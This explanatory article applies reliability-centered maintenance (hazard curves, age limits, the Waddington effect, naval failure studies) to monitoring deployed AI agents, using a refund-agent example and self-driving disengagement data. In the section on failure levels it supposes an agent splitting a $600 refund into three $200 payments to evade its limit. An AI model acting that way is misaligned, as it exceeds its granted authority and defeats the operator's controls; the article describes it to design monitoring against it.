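# Monitoring, retesting and retiring deployed AI systems when failures do not follow a wear pattern

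## Reliability-centered maintenance and its six failure curves

An organization that deploys an AI system must decide when to re-examine it and what to look for. Maintenance engineers have long faced the same questions about aircraft, ships and power plants. Since the late 1970s, many have used reliability-centered maintenance (RCM), a method for choosing maintenance tasks based on each failure's causes and consequences. RCM grew out of airline records showing that most types of aircraft equipment had no age at which they began to wear out, so rebuilding or replacing them on a fixed schedule did little good.

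A deployed model is a trained neural network that answers requests from people or other software. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop: the model picks an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. Neither wears physically. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and answering a request reads those numbers without changing them. The weights stay the same unless the operator trains the model further. The chips that run the model do age, but the operator can move the weights to new chips and keep the same model. A model or agent can still begin to fail more often because its users, inputs or tools change or because its operator updates it, but these changes are not wear and need not happen at a particular age.

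### How airlines came to doubt the overhaul schedule

According to *The Development of Scheduled Maintenance Programs for Naval Aircraft* (Rose, 1984), mechanics in the first years of aviation often all but rebuilt an aircraft for each flight. The intervals between rebuilds grew as aircraft became more complicated, but through the Second World War the aim was still largely to make equipment reliable by restoring it to like-new condition. Around the 1930s, the US Department of Commerce and other agencies began to require inspections and overhauls at fixed intervals, according to *Nowlan and Heap's reliability-based maintenance method* (Zwingelstein, 2015).

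Because mechanical parts wear out, it seemed that a machine made of them should fail more often as it aged, and that more frequent overhauls should make it safer. The only remaining task was to find the right age limit, the fixed age at which mechanics rework or discard an item regardless of its condition.

Early jet airliners, such as the Douglas DC-8, produced enough failure records to test this. Airlines stopped overhauling every turbojet engine on a schedule. When an engine failed, engineers examined it, usually made the repair it needed and put it back into service. In 1961 a joint committee of the US aviation regulator and the airlines reported that "reliability and overhaul time control are not necessarily directly associated topics" (quoted in Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*). Statistical studies of failure records also found that age limits had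 little or no effect on how often many items failed.

In 1967 airlines, manufacturers and the regulator formed the Maintenance Steering Group to work out what scheduled maintenance the new Boeing 747 needed. The DC-8 had entered service years earlier with 339 tasks that required mechanics to remove a component on schedule. The 747 started with eight, and the Douglas DC-10, whose program was based on a revised version of the group's method, had seven. These counts only roughly measure what the new approach achieved, because they compare different aircraft and the method also let maintenance analysts influence the design. But airlines also used the revised method to rewrite the maintenance programs of jets already in service, and Rose reports that those jets had lower costs and were available more often, with no loss of safety.

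The US Navy hired United Airlines between 1972 and 1974 to apply the method to two patrol aircraft and the F-4J fighter. The fighter's new maintenance program brought no large savings at first, but Navy engineers then used the analysis to lengthen the interval between major depot overhauls from 36 months to 42 and then 48. The Defense Department later commissioned a full account of the method from United. Two maintenance specialists at the airline, Nowlan and Heap (1978), wrote *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM)*, which gave the method its name and set out the age data behind it.

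### Failure, survival and hazard

An RCM analysis starts from what a system is for. A functional failure occurs when the system no longer does what it is required to do, so the requirement has to be exact. NASA, which uses RCM for its buildings and plant, gives the example of a pump. The engineer has to state the required flow rate, pressure and efficiency, because "moves water" is too vague. A pump that still turns has failed if it delivers too little water, but a loss of performance is not a failure if the pump still meets every requirement.

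A potential failure is a detectable sign that a functional failure is coming, such as growing vibration in a fan. The P–F interval, the time between the first detectable sign and the functional failure, limits how far apart checks can be.

A hidden failure is one that nobody notices in normal operation, and it typically affects a safeguard. NASA points out that the same model of exhaust fan can serve a restroom or a system that clears smoke from a building. Somebody complains if the restroom fan stops, but if the smoke fan seizes while idle, nobody may find out until there is a fire. The seized fan causes harm only when a second event occurs and the fan is needed. Nowlan and Heap use similar logic to grade other failures. When one failure leaves an aircraft safe but a second would be critical, mechanics have to correct the first before the aircraft departs again.

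RCM then asks how the risk of failure varies with age, and this takes two quantities. The survival probability is the share of units that reach a given age without failing. The hazard is the probability of failing in the next interval, given survival so far; RCM texts call it the conditional probability of failure. In an example from Nowlan and Heap, 69.2% of engines reach 1,000 hours of operation, and 5.3% of the original group fail in the next 200 hours, which leaves 63.9% at 1,200 hours. The hazard for that interval counts only the engines still running when it began:

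hazard = (0.692 − 0.639) / 0.692 = 0.053 / 0.692 ≈ 0.077, or 7.7%

The division matters because a raw count of failures at each age can mislead. Suppose 1,000 units each have a 10% chance of failing in every interval. About 100 fail in the first interval, 90 in the second, 81 in the third and 39 in the tenth. The count falls because fewer units remain, not because the surviving units have become more reliable.

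The average age at failure can also mislead, because it does not show whether risk rises with age. If the hazard is constant, about 63% of units fail before they reach the average, and a unit at twice that age is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. For this reason, NASA cautions against the common practice of setting overhaul intervals from the mean time between failures.

### The six curves

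Over a number of years, United's analysts plotted hazard against operating age since manufacture, overhaul or repair for many types of aircraft equipment. The plots fell into six shapes, which Nowlan and Heap labeled A to F.

| Curve | How the hazard changes with age | Share of item types | Could an age limit help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the "bathtub" | High at first, then low and steady, then a marked rise | 4% | Perhaps, if many units survive to the rise |
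| B | Constant or slowly rising, then a marked rise | 2% | Perhaps, on the same condition |
| C | Gradual rise with no identifiable wear-out age | 5% | Rarely |
| D | Low when new, then a quick climb to a constant level | 7% | No |
| E | Constant at all ages | 14% | No |
| F | High at first, then constant or very slowly rising | 68% | No |

The bathtub curve, which many engineers had thought was normal for machines, fitted 4% of United's item types. Only curves A and B include wear-out, a marked rise in hazard beyond some age, and together they cover 6%. Aircraft piston engines followed curve B. Turbine engines followed curve C, in which older units are somewhat more likely to fail but there is no clear age at which to act. An age limit might benefit the 11% of item types on curves A, B and C, but could not benefit the 89% on curves D, E and F.

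The case against scheduled overhaul is strongest for curve F, which is common in electronic equipment. Its hazard starts high because of early-life failure (or infant mortality), the extra failures that occur just after release, repair or update. A unit is most dependable once it has passed through this period. Rose observes that a scheduled overhaul returns such a unit to the start of the curve, so the airline pays for work that raises the average failure rate.

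RCM texts describe a constant hazard as "random failure", meaning that the chance of failure does not depend on age. These failures still have causes, such as a lightning strike or a technician dropping the component, but neither depends on how long the component has been in service.

Engineers often summarize such data with a Weibull distribution, in which the share of units surviving to age t is exp(−(t/η)^β). The scale η is the age by which 63% of units have failed. The hazard falls with age if the shape parameter β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. A β above 1 does not show that an age limit would help, because the hazard may rise only slowly, as in curve C. A single Weibull distribution also cannot reproduce the bathtub curve, whose hazard falls and later rises.

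The percentages are shares of item types, not of failures, so a valve that breaks every month counts the same as a gearbox that breaks once in ten years. They therefore do not show that 89% of aircraft failures were unrelated to age, although NASA's guide mistakenly presents them as shares of total failures. The guide also gives the curves different letters (its bathtub is Type E), so a letter quoted in later work needs checking against the 1978 report. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* warns that the figures describe one airline's equipment and are not averages for industry.

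Later studies found the same shapes in different proportions. Reliabilityweb compares United's results with a 1973 study by Broberg and a 1982 study by the US Navy, and the bathtub curve fitted only 3–4% of items in all three. But about 20% of the Navy's items had an identifiable wear-out period, which the article attributes partly to corrosion at sea. Most of the Navy's items also lacked the early-life failures common at United, apparently because the Navy tests equipment and runs it in before a ship enters service, so many weak units fail before counting begins. Both differences suggest that an item's failure curve depends on its setting and on when its age starts being measured, so a curve from one setting cannot simply be applied to another.

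The Navy's submarine maintenance planners began producing their own curves in 1998. They needed records of when each component entered service, when mechanics last renewed it, and when it failed. An engineer read the repair reports, discarded those with too little detail to interpret, and marked which of the rest described a functional failure. Software calculated each component's age at failure, counted from its last renewal, and grouped the failures into age brackets, usually of twelve months. It then divided the number of failures in each bracket by the number of components at risk of failure in that bracket. After three years, the planners found that overhaul timing had no relationship to reliability in most cases.

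If an airline removes every unit at 2,000 hours, it has no data on the hazard at 3,000. To get that data, it has to let some units run longer and watch them, which RCM practitioners call age exploration. United built its curves while it was extending its overhaul intervals, and the submarine force used the same approach in the early 1970s.

### Why complex items have no common failure age

Simple items, such as tires, brake pads and compressor blades, have one or a few ways of failing. Use steadily reduces their resistance to failure, and they tend to fail around a typical age, though the spread can still be wide. NASA describes rig tests in which thirty identical ball bearings ran until they failed. Their lives varied so much that the agency judged no time-based maintenance schedule effective.

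Complex items have many failure modes, each with its own average age at failure. Suppose a machine has twenty parts that all wear out, with typical lives ranging from 500 to 10,000 hours. A plot of failure rate against age would show wear-out for any single part but might not for the whole machine, because a seal fails at 600 hours in one unit and a bearing at 7,000 hours in another. Each repair also renews only one part, so the machine soon holds parts of very different ages, and the time since its last overhaul predicts little about which part will fail next.

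If the failure modes are independent, the machine's hazard over a short interval is roughly the sum of the hazards of its modes. Twenty curves that peak at different ages can add up to a nearly flat one, so a machine with a flat curve can still have a part that definitely wears out. If one mode accounts for most of the failures, the total curve will have roughly that mode's shape, and an age limit aimed at that mode may make sense even though the machine is complex.

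An AI agent has a similar mixture of failure modes. The model may misread a request, a website may change its layout, or a security certificate may expire. The certificate expires on a known date, and its owner should renew it before then, but that date is no reason to expect the other failures at the same time. Setting a date for replacing the whole agent would require evidence about its dominant failure modes.

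### Four tasks and a fallback

Nowlan and Heap reduce scheduled maintenance to four tasks:

- **Inspect for potential failures.** Mechanics check an item's condition repeatedly and act only when they find a warning sign, a practice now usually called condition monitoring.
- **Rework.** Mechanics overhaul an item before it passes a maximum age, in the expectation that this restores its resistance to failure.
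- **Discard.** Mechanics throw an item away before it passes a maximum age and fit a new one.
- **Test for hidden failures.** Mechanics run a failure-finding test to learn whether a function that nobody sees in normal operation still works.

A maintenance task must suit the way the item fails and be worth doing. For failures that threaten safety, a task is worth doing if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. For other failures, the decision depends on cost, and an organization may sensibly let a cheap item run until it breaks if the failure is harmless. Rework and discard to an economic life both require a known wear-out age. Nowlan and Heap keep a separate use of discard for critical failures, with tests to establish a life limit below which no failures are expected. They do not accept rework as protection against critical failures, because it addresses only some of the ways a complex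 item can fail and leaves too much risk from the others.

If no maintenance task reduces a safety risk enough, the fallback is redesign. Maintenance can at best preserve the reliability that a design allows, so an item that is too dangerous even in perfect condition will stay too dangerous under any maintenance schedule. Aircraft designers often accept that a component will fail and add a second way to perform its function, so that the failure causes expense or delay without endangering the flight.

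## When an age limit prevents failures and when it does not

Nowlan and Heap accept scheduled rework only under three conditions. The item's risk of failure must start to rise quickly at an identifiable age, a large share of units must survive to that age, and the rework must restore a unit's original resistance to failure. An operator who replaces a deployed AI model every six months, whatever its condition, makes similar assumptions about the model and its successor.

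### What scheduled rework requires

A rapid rise in hazard usually has a physical cause. The Whole Building Design Guide, an online reference for people who design and run buildings, reserves interval-based maintenance for items that abrade, erode or corrode, materials that weaken through fatigue or embrittlement, and other cases with a clear link between age and failure. The rise also has to last for an age limit to be worthwhile. SUBMEPP, the US Navy office that plans submarine maintenance, found that some components' failure rates climb sharply and soon drop again, because most of the units that were going to fail have already failed and been repaired. An overhaul just before such a short peak may prevent too few failures to pay for itself.

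The share of units that survive to an age limit matters because the limit does nothing for those that fail earlier. Suppose a pump has a seal that wears out at 3,000 hours, but causes unrelated to age stop the pump about once every 1,000 hours, and each repair includes a new seal. Only about 5% of pumps will run for 3,000 hours without a repair, so a limit at that age could help only those 5%, even though the seal does wear out.

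Rework often leaves a unit less reliable than a new one. CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, found that the reliability of parts in the APG-65 fighter radar fell quickly over the first few repair cycles and then stabilized. SUBMEPP checks for this problem by not resetting a component's recorded age after an overhaul. If the overhaul worked, the failure rate drops at that age. One type of air dehydrator failed more often as it aged, but an engineer compared overhauled units with new ones and found that another overhaul would bring little improvement.

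### How a limit changes the failure rate

Without an age limit, a fleet's failure rate is the average of the rates for units younger and older than some age T, weighted by the hours each group runs. A limit at T removes the older group and leaves the younger group's rate. The limit therefore lowers the fleet's failure rate only if units older than T fail more often per hour than younger ones.

If the hazard is constant, the two rates are equal. Let λ be the hazard per hour, so that a share exp(−λt) of units survives to age t. Mechanics install a unit and replace it when it fails or reaches age T, whichever comes first. The probability that it fails before T is 1 − exp(−λT). Its average time in service is the area under the survival curve from 0 to T, which is (1 − exp(−λT))/λ. Dividing the expected failures by the expected hours gives the failure rate:

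failures per hour = (1 − exp(−λT)) ÷ [(1 − exp(−λT))/λ] = λ

When the hazard is constant, the age limit cancels out of the formula for the failure rate, so every limit gives the same rate. For example, at a hazard of 0.5 failures per 1,000 hours, a 1,000-hour limit means that 39% of units fail before mechanics replace them, and the average unit runs for 787 hours. With a 4,000-hour limit, 86% fail and the average unit runs for 1,729 hours. Both limits give 0.5 failures per 1,000 hours. With no limit, the shop handles 500 units per million hours of operation, and the 1,000-hour limit raises that to about 1,270 without preventing any failures.

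On curve F, scheduled replacement raises the failure rate because each new unit starts in its riskiest period. Suppose a unit has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in each of its first 100 hours and a 1-in-10,000 chance in each hour after that. If mechanics replace units only when they fail, the fleet has about 0.11 failures per 1,000 hours of operation. A 1,000-hour limit raises the rate to 0.20, and a 500-hour limit raises it to 0.29.

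### An engine for which a limit did help

Nowlan and Heap calculated the effect of age limits on the Pratt & Whitney JT8D-7, a turbine engine that powered early Boeing 737s. In the table below, scheduled removals are total shop visits minus failures.

| Age limit | Failures per 1,000 hours | Shop visits per million hours | Scheduled removals per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.552 | 552 | 0 |
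| 2,000 hours | 0.416 | 718 | 302 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.368 | 1,193 | 825 |

Here the limits do reduce failures, because the engine's hazard rises with age. The table implies about 0.37 failures per 1,000 hours among engines younger than 1,000 hours, 0.49 among those between 1,000 and 2,000 hours, and 1.0 among older ones. Curve C has no clear wear-out age, so the choice of limit depends on how much extra shop work each prevented failure is worth.

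A 2,000-hour limit prevents 136 failures per million hours and adds 166 shop visits, or about 1.2 visits for each failure prevented. Tightening the limit to 1,000 hours prevents only 48 more failures and adds another 475 visits, or about ten for each additional failure prevented. If cost is the only concern, the 2,000-hour limit saves money when a failure costs more than about 2.2 times as much as a scheduled removal. Tightening it to 1,000 hours saves more money only when a failure costs more than about eleven times as much as a scheduled removal.

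These figures apply only if every shop visit returns the engine to age zero. The benefit shrinks if an overhaul restores only part of the engine's original reliability or introduces faults.

### When maintenance causes failures

A mechanic who takes a working machine apart for preventive maintenance can misalign a bearing or forget to lubricate it. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance* (2002), a guide for nuclear plant staff, models this risk together with early-life failures. It also weighs the reliability that maintenance adds against the time equipment spends out of service.

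The best-known evidence that scheduled maintenance can do harm comes from the Second World War, when the geneticist C. H. Waddington worked in operational research, the scientific study of military operations, for the Royal Air Force. *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* (Ignizio, 2010) describes two squadrons of Liberator bombers in Northern Ireland. In July 1943 they had about 40 aircraft in total, of which only about 20 were ready to fly at any time. Waddington's team counted the unscheduled repairs in each ten hours of flying after a scheduled inspection. Repairs rose soon after the inspection, then fell to about six per ten hours by the time the next one was nearly due.

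Waddington concluded that "inspection tends to increase breakdowns" by disturbing machinery that had been working well enough. He also saw no sign that breakdowns became more frequent again after 40 to 50 hours, so the data did not support inspecting at that age. His work stayed secret for 30 years. According to STLE's *Sometimes less is better*, Nowlan and Heap did not know of it when they found that preventive maintenance could raise failure rates.

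The Liberator data are suggestive but do not settle the cause. Crews may have reported more faults just after an inspection because they were checking the mechanics' work. The graph also shows the number of repairs in each period rather than the rate among aircraft that reached it, so fewer aircraft reaching the later periods could explain part of the decline.

A popular claim about what followed has much weaker support. Ignizio writes that new maintenance practices increased the effective size of Coastal Command's fleet by more than 60%. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), gives a similar figure but explains it differently. In three months of a five-month trial, one squadron of Whitley bombers beat its previous record for flying per aircraft by 61%. The history attributes most of the gain to better planning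 of flights, which kept the mechanics fully occupied, and reports little other change in how they worked. If this is where the 60% figure comes from, it is not evidence for doing fewer inspections.

Waddington's method of plotting aircraft failures against time since the last inspection remains useful. An analyst who plots failures only against total age will miss a peak that follows each inspection, because different aircraft are inspected at different ages. An update can disturb an AI system much as an inspection can disturb an aircraft, so time since the last change may be more informative than time since release.

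### What later studies found

Of the later studies, Broberg's also covered aircraft, the US Navy's 1982 study covered surface ships, and SUBMEPP's covered 52 types of submarine component, including simple valves, circuit breakers, refrigeration plants and turbine generators. The table groups the curves by whether an age limit might help. Its figures come from WBDG and, for submarines, from Reliabilityweb.

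| Share of item types | United | Broberg | Navy ships | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wear-out (curves A and B) | 6% | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Gradual rise (curve C) | 5% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| No wear-out zone (curves D, E and F) | 89% | 92% | 77% | 71% |
| High hazard when new (curves A and F, also included above) | 72% | 69% | 32% | 8% |

The two aircraft studies agree closely. The naval studies found age-related failure in two to three times as large a share of item types, with 23% on ships and 29% on submarines, compared with 11% at United. The choice of equipment probably explains some of the difference, in addition to corrosion at sea. Every submarine component on curve B was a valve or worked like one. Most of the submarine sample was mechanical, and early-life failure is more common in electrical devices.

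The submarine figures also depend on the thresholds the analysts chose. SUBMEPP put a component on curve C only if its annual failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least 10% of the variation. At that slope, a failure rate of 10% a year would take 33 years to reach 20%. Some components in the "no wear-out zone" row therefore did fail more often as they aged, but the increase was too small for the analysts to count as wear.

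Analysts must also choose which repairs reset a component's age to zero. One item, a desurger, contained a rubber bladder whose failure rate rose sharply at 133 months. The desurger followed curve B when its age was reset after any repair that renewed it, but curve C when its age was reset only after scheduled renewals. Under the second rule, many units counted as old had already been renewed by unplanned repairs. Most of the submarine analyses reset age only after scheduled renewals, so the 17% on curve C may include other items with a definite wear-out age.

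Both ways of counting are valid. An engineer who wants to improve the bladder needs to know each bladder's actual age. A planner who wants to know whether the existing overhaul schedule helps can ignore the unplanned repairs, since they will happen with or without the schedule.

### How far the objections reach

Critics have raised several objections to conclusions from these curves, but it still holds that most of the item types in these studies showed no wear-out age within the ages observed, under the maintenance they received. That is enough to reject an age limit that rests only on the assumption that old equipment must be worse. It does not show that most equipment never wears out, or that a particular item will run safely forever.

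A flat failure curve may start to rise beyond the age at which an airline replaces its parts. Age exploration can test for this by extending the interval. The Navy had doubled the overhaul intervals of most of the submarine components on curves D, E and F without exposing a wear-out age.

Analysts also do not have to follow each unit from installation to failure. Reliabilityweb points out that a reader of obituaries who knows the ages of the local population can compare the risks of dying at 30 and at 80 without waiting 80 years. But this works only if some people have reached 80. SUBMEPP therefore makes no forecast beyond the age of the oldest components in its data. It describes the money not spent on deleted overhauls as cost avoidance, which will become a true saving only if failure rates stay flat.

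Ron Moore and Doug Plucknette, maintenance consultants writing for Reliabilityweb, add that the published curves have no time scales. The period of early-life failure might last a day for an electronic instrument, 30 days for a bearing and a year for a transformer. They also object to sorting the curves into "age-related" and "random", because early-life failure depends on age too. Both points are fair and make the curves less useful as a guide to when to act, but neither is evidence of a wear-out age where the data show none.

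The most serious failures leave the fewest records. An airline cannot wait for enough crashes to plot a curve, and a successful maintenance program prevents the events an analyst would need to count. Engineers call this the Resnikoff conundrum, after Howard Resnikoff, the mathematician who wrote a mathematical description of United's program. A clean record therefore cannot by itself justify dropping a task that protects against a critical failure, because the task may be the reason the record is clean.

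For critical failures, RCM uses other evidence, including physical tests, backup equipment and inspection for potential failures. Warning signs are often much more common than the failures they precede, so they can supply data even when failures are rare. The maintenance plan for Trident submarines called for replacing the hydraulic cylinders in the torpedo tubes every 160 months. The repair records for the cylinders that move one type of valve contained mostly fluid leaks and only one functional failure. The rate of these problems did not rise with age, and routine pressure and timing tests caught deterioration early enough for repair. An engineer therefore deleted the scheduled replacement, which avoided $2.3 million in costs across the class.

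That decision was reasonable because the tests covered the relevant risk. Where a failure threatens safety and no such test exists, SUBMEPP prefers to lengthen the overhaul interval rather than delete the overhaul. It also warns engineers to look for safety failures that could first appear as equipment reaches ages nobody has observed.

An old aircraft can take more work to maintain than a new one even if its components' failure rates do not rise with age. *Aging Aircraft*, a report from the research organization RAND, reviewed earlier studies and found that they consistently showed maintenance work increasing as aircraft aged. Engine overhauls also took more work, but few of the studies had looked at components. The total workload can grow because each repair takes longer, because the airframe corrodes and cracks, or because many small increases add up. A planner therefore needs to find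 out which items are causing the increase before setting an age limit on any of them.

The last objection is that a group's hazard can fall even though no unit improves, because units that look identical can differ in quality. Suppose half the units in a fleet have a constant hazard of 1 failure per 1,000 hours and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.1 per 1,000 hours. The group's hazard starts at 0.55. The bad units fail sooner, so the survivors are increasingly the good ones, and the group's hazard falls to 0.23 at 2,000 hours and 0.11 at 5,000. On a plot, this decline looks like early-life failure followed by improvement.

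CNA found that some APG-65 radar parts were "lemons", less reliable than others even after its analysts accounted for a comprehensive set of other factors. Such differences in quality may also explain why some items followed United's curve F. Mixed quality can also hide wear. If every unit's hazard slowly rises while the worst units drop out, the group's hazard curve may stay flat.

The group's curve still applies when setting one age limit for all units, provided that replacements come from the same mixed stock. A unit that has lasted 5,000 hours is probably a good one, and swapping it for a new unit of unknown quality would raise the expected number of failures. The remedy depends on why units fail early. Running every unit in before service helps if new units have faults that early use exposes. If some units are permanently worse, the operator does better to track each unit by serial number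 and retire the bad ones early, since repeating the same repair may not fix them.

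## Defining failure and measuring exposure for a deployed AI system

United's analysts could plot failure curves because they knew what counted as a failure and how many hours each unit had run, but many operators of AI systems know neither. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025, where one participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The paper also reports that monitoring depends heavily on the use case, so each operator has to work out much of what to monitor, and how, for itself.

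Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, applied three principles from reliability engineering to machine learning: prevent failures, identify them and maintain the system. They described maintenance as a largely open problem. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that any claim of reliability, such as "the agent is 99.8% reliable", needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the evidence holds.

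### Writing the definition before collecting data

Suppose an online shop deploys an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and checks the returns policy. It then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the request to a clerk. Before collecting any data, the shop might write the following:

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Function | Pay eligible refunds of up to $200 in full to the original payment method; refuse ineligible requests and give the correct reason; pass larger or unclear cases to a clerk; settle at least 70% of eligible requests without a clerk |
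| Operating envelope | Retail customers writing in English about orders from the past 90 days, including customers who try to trick the agent; one named model version, one prompt and three tools (order lookup, policy search, payment) |
| Failure events | Paying an ineligible request; paying the wrong amount or account; paying twice; refusing an eligible request; misstating the policy; revealing another customer's data; paying without first looking up the order; keeping a case that belongs with a clerk |
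| Severity classes | Minor: no money or data affected. Moderate: one customer and at most $200. Serious: several customers, more than $200, or any personal data. Critical: losses above $10,000 |
| Unit of exposure | One refund request, from first message to final decision; payment calls as a second unit |

A correct handover to a clerk counts as a success. Pan and colleagues likewise consider a system's behavior reliable when it recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and asks a person. But under this rule alone, an agent that handed over every request would never fail, so the shop's definition of the function includes the 70% minimum.

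An agent can also fail and still produce the right result, for example by paying the correct amount by luck without opening the order record. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, but they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by defining the failure in terms of logged actions, such as a payment with no earlier order lookup.

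Failures should be grouped into severity classes because an average can hide the worst cases. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Suppose that in 100,000 requests the agent makes 300 wrong payments costing $40 each and has one runaway episode costing $60,000. The risk is $0.72 per request and the average failure costs $239, which is far from the cost of either a wrong payment or the runaway episode. Separate rates for each class show that the runaway episode accounts for most of the loss.

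The choice of exposure unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose one version of the agent makes 30,000 tool calls to settle 10,000 requests and fails 30 times, while another makes 60,000 calls to settle the same number of requests and fails 45 times. The second version is worse per 1,000 requests (4.5 failures against 3) but better per 1,000 tool calls (0.75 against 1). Customers care about requests, so the shop should judge the agent by failures per request. Failures per tool call may help an engineer find the cause.

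The shop also has to decide how to find failures. A customer who receives too little will probably complain, but one who receives too much may not, so a clerk can check a random sample of closed requests. If the clerk checks 2,000 of 100,000 requests and finds six wrong payments, the best estimate for all 100,000 is 300 wrong payments, but with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 650. Even if the clerk checks 3,000 requests and finds no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

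An operator who writes these definitions after seeing the results can leave out inconvenient failures. If the operator changes them later, the failure rate can jump even though the agent behaves as before.

### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, which help an engineer find the part of the system that needs repair. The refund agent could fail at each of them:

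- **Component.** The policy search returns last year's rules, so the agent promises a refund that the shop no longer offers. Pan and colleagues place a real case at this level, in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The shop can remove the old rules from the search index.
- **Operating loop.** The payment tool pays a refund but times out before confirming it. The agent tries again and pays twice. Giving each refund a unique reference would let the payment system reject the second attempt.
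- **Agent conduct.** A customer asks for $600, and the agent makes three payments of $200 to stay under its limit. Each payment looks ordinary, but together they exceed the agent's authority. A separate program that adds up payments for each order can block them.
- **Network and governance.** A second agent checks refunds for fraud, but it reads only the refund agent's summary and repeats its mistakes. The shop can give the checking agent the original order record and make a named employee responsible for its alerts.

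The operating-loop level concerns whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when it should have. The conduct level concerns whether its actions stayed within its authority. A serious incident can involve failures at several levels, so an engineer should record each one rather than look for a single cause. If the shop adds a fraud-checking agent built on the same model, it cannot multiply the two agents' failure rates to find how often both will miss a fraud, because they may fail on the same cases.

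### Why a count is not a rate

Tests of self-driving cars have produced one of the few public records of both failures and exposure. California required companies testing these cars to report the miles driven and every disengagement, which is when a car leaves self-driving mode because the technology fails or the test driver needs to take control for safety. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes the repository that distributes the data. Pan and colleagues reanalyzed 479 disengagements that four companies reported between December 2017 and November 2019.

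For each company, they modeled the monthly number of disengagements as a Poisson count, the standard model for independent events, with an expected value of:

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven in month t × exp(α + βt)

α sets the starting rate per mile and β sets the trend. The rate is multiplied by exp(β) each month, so disengagements per mile are falling when exp(β) is below 1. In the table below, the 95% ranges are calculated from the standard errors that Pan and colleagues report, and the mileages come from an earlier study of the same events.

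| Company | Disengagements | Thousand miles | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range for monthly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo has the highest count but the lowest rate per mile. Pony AI has the lowest count, and Zoox has the highest rate per mile, about seven times Waymo's.

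Waymo's apparent improvement depends on how much the monthly counts vary. In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. Real events often cluster, for example when one software fault or difficult route causes several disengagements in the same month, and this makes the variance larger than the mean (overdispersion). Pan and colleagues measured overdispersion with a ratio φ, which is about 1 when a Poisson model fits. It was 1.09 for Cruise, 1.12 for Zoox, 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI.

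To allow for the clustering, they multiplied each standard error by the square root of φ. Waymo's β of −0.021 was 1.9 standard errors below zero with the original standard error of 0.011, which is borderline. With the corrected standard error of 0.016, it is only 1.3 standard errors below zero, so the trend cannot be distinguished from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still show clear declines after the correction.

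The corrected range runs from a 70% fall in Waymo's rate over two years to a rise of nearly 30%, so the rate did not necessarily stay flat. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring rather than report progress.

The earlier study, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021), was more favorable to Waymo. It modeled each vehicle separately, let the rate follow a curve, and estimated that Waymo's rate fell from nearly 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.05. The study also found that all of Pony AI's disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day, so Pony AI's steep improvement is estimated partly from very little early driving. Neither study includes road type or traffic, so a company's rate could also fall because it moved its tests to easier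 streets.

A disengagement is not a crash, and it doesn't reliably indicate danger, because a cautious driver may take over from a car that would have coped, and a car may do something dangerous without the driver intervening. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies, so the table does not show that Zoox's cars were seven times as dangerous as Waymo's.

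California has since dropped disengagement reports. Companies must instead report system failures, cars stuck in traffic lanes, hard braking during tests and total miles, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Hard braking is defined as a drop in speed of at least 3 meters per second, with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A computer can apply that definition consistently, whereas a disengagement often depended on a driver's judgment.

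For the refund agent, the nearest equivalent of a disengagement is an intervention by a clerk. The shop should count these interventions separately from wrong payments, because clerks may intervene less often when the agent improves or when they are too busy to check its work.

### Choosing a clock

A failure curve also needs a definition of age. Suppose a developer finished training the refund agent's model in January and the shop last changed the prompt in September. By October the agent has handled 200,000 requests, and it is now making the twelfth tool call in a conversation. Each of these facts gives the agent a different age:

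- **Time since training** suits failures that arise because the world has changed since the model learned about it.
- **Time since the last change** suits faults that an update introduces.
- **Cumulative use** suits problems that build up across requests, such as incorrect notes in an agent's saved memory.
- **Position within a run** suits errors that build up during one long task.

For the same set of failures, the failure rate can appear to change with age on one clock and stay constant on another. In the invented data below, the shop keeps the same model for nine months but changes the prompt every three months. The agent handles 10,000 requests a month, and the first three columns of numbers give its monthly failures.

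| Time since training | First month after change | Second month | Third month | Failures per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 7–9 (prompt 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Months 10–12 (prompt 2) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Months 13–15 (prompt 3) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3.0 |
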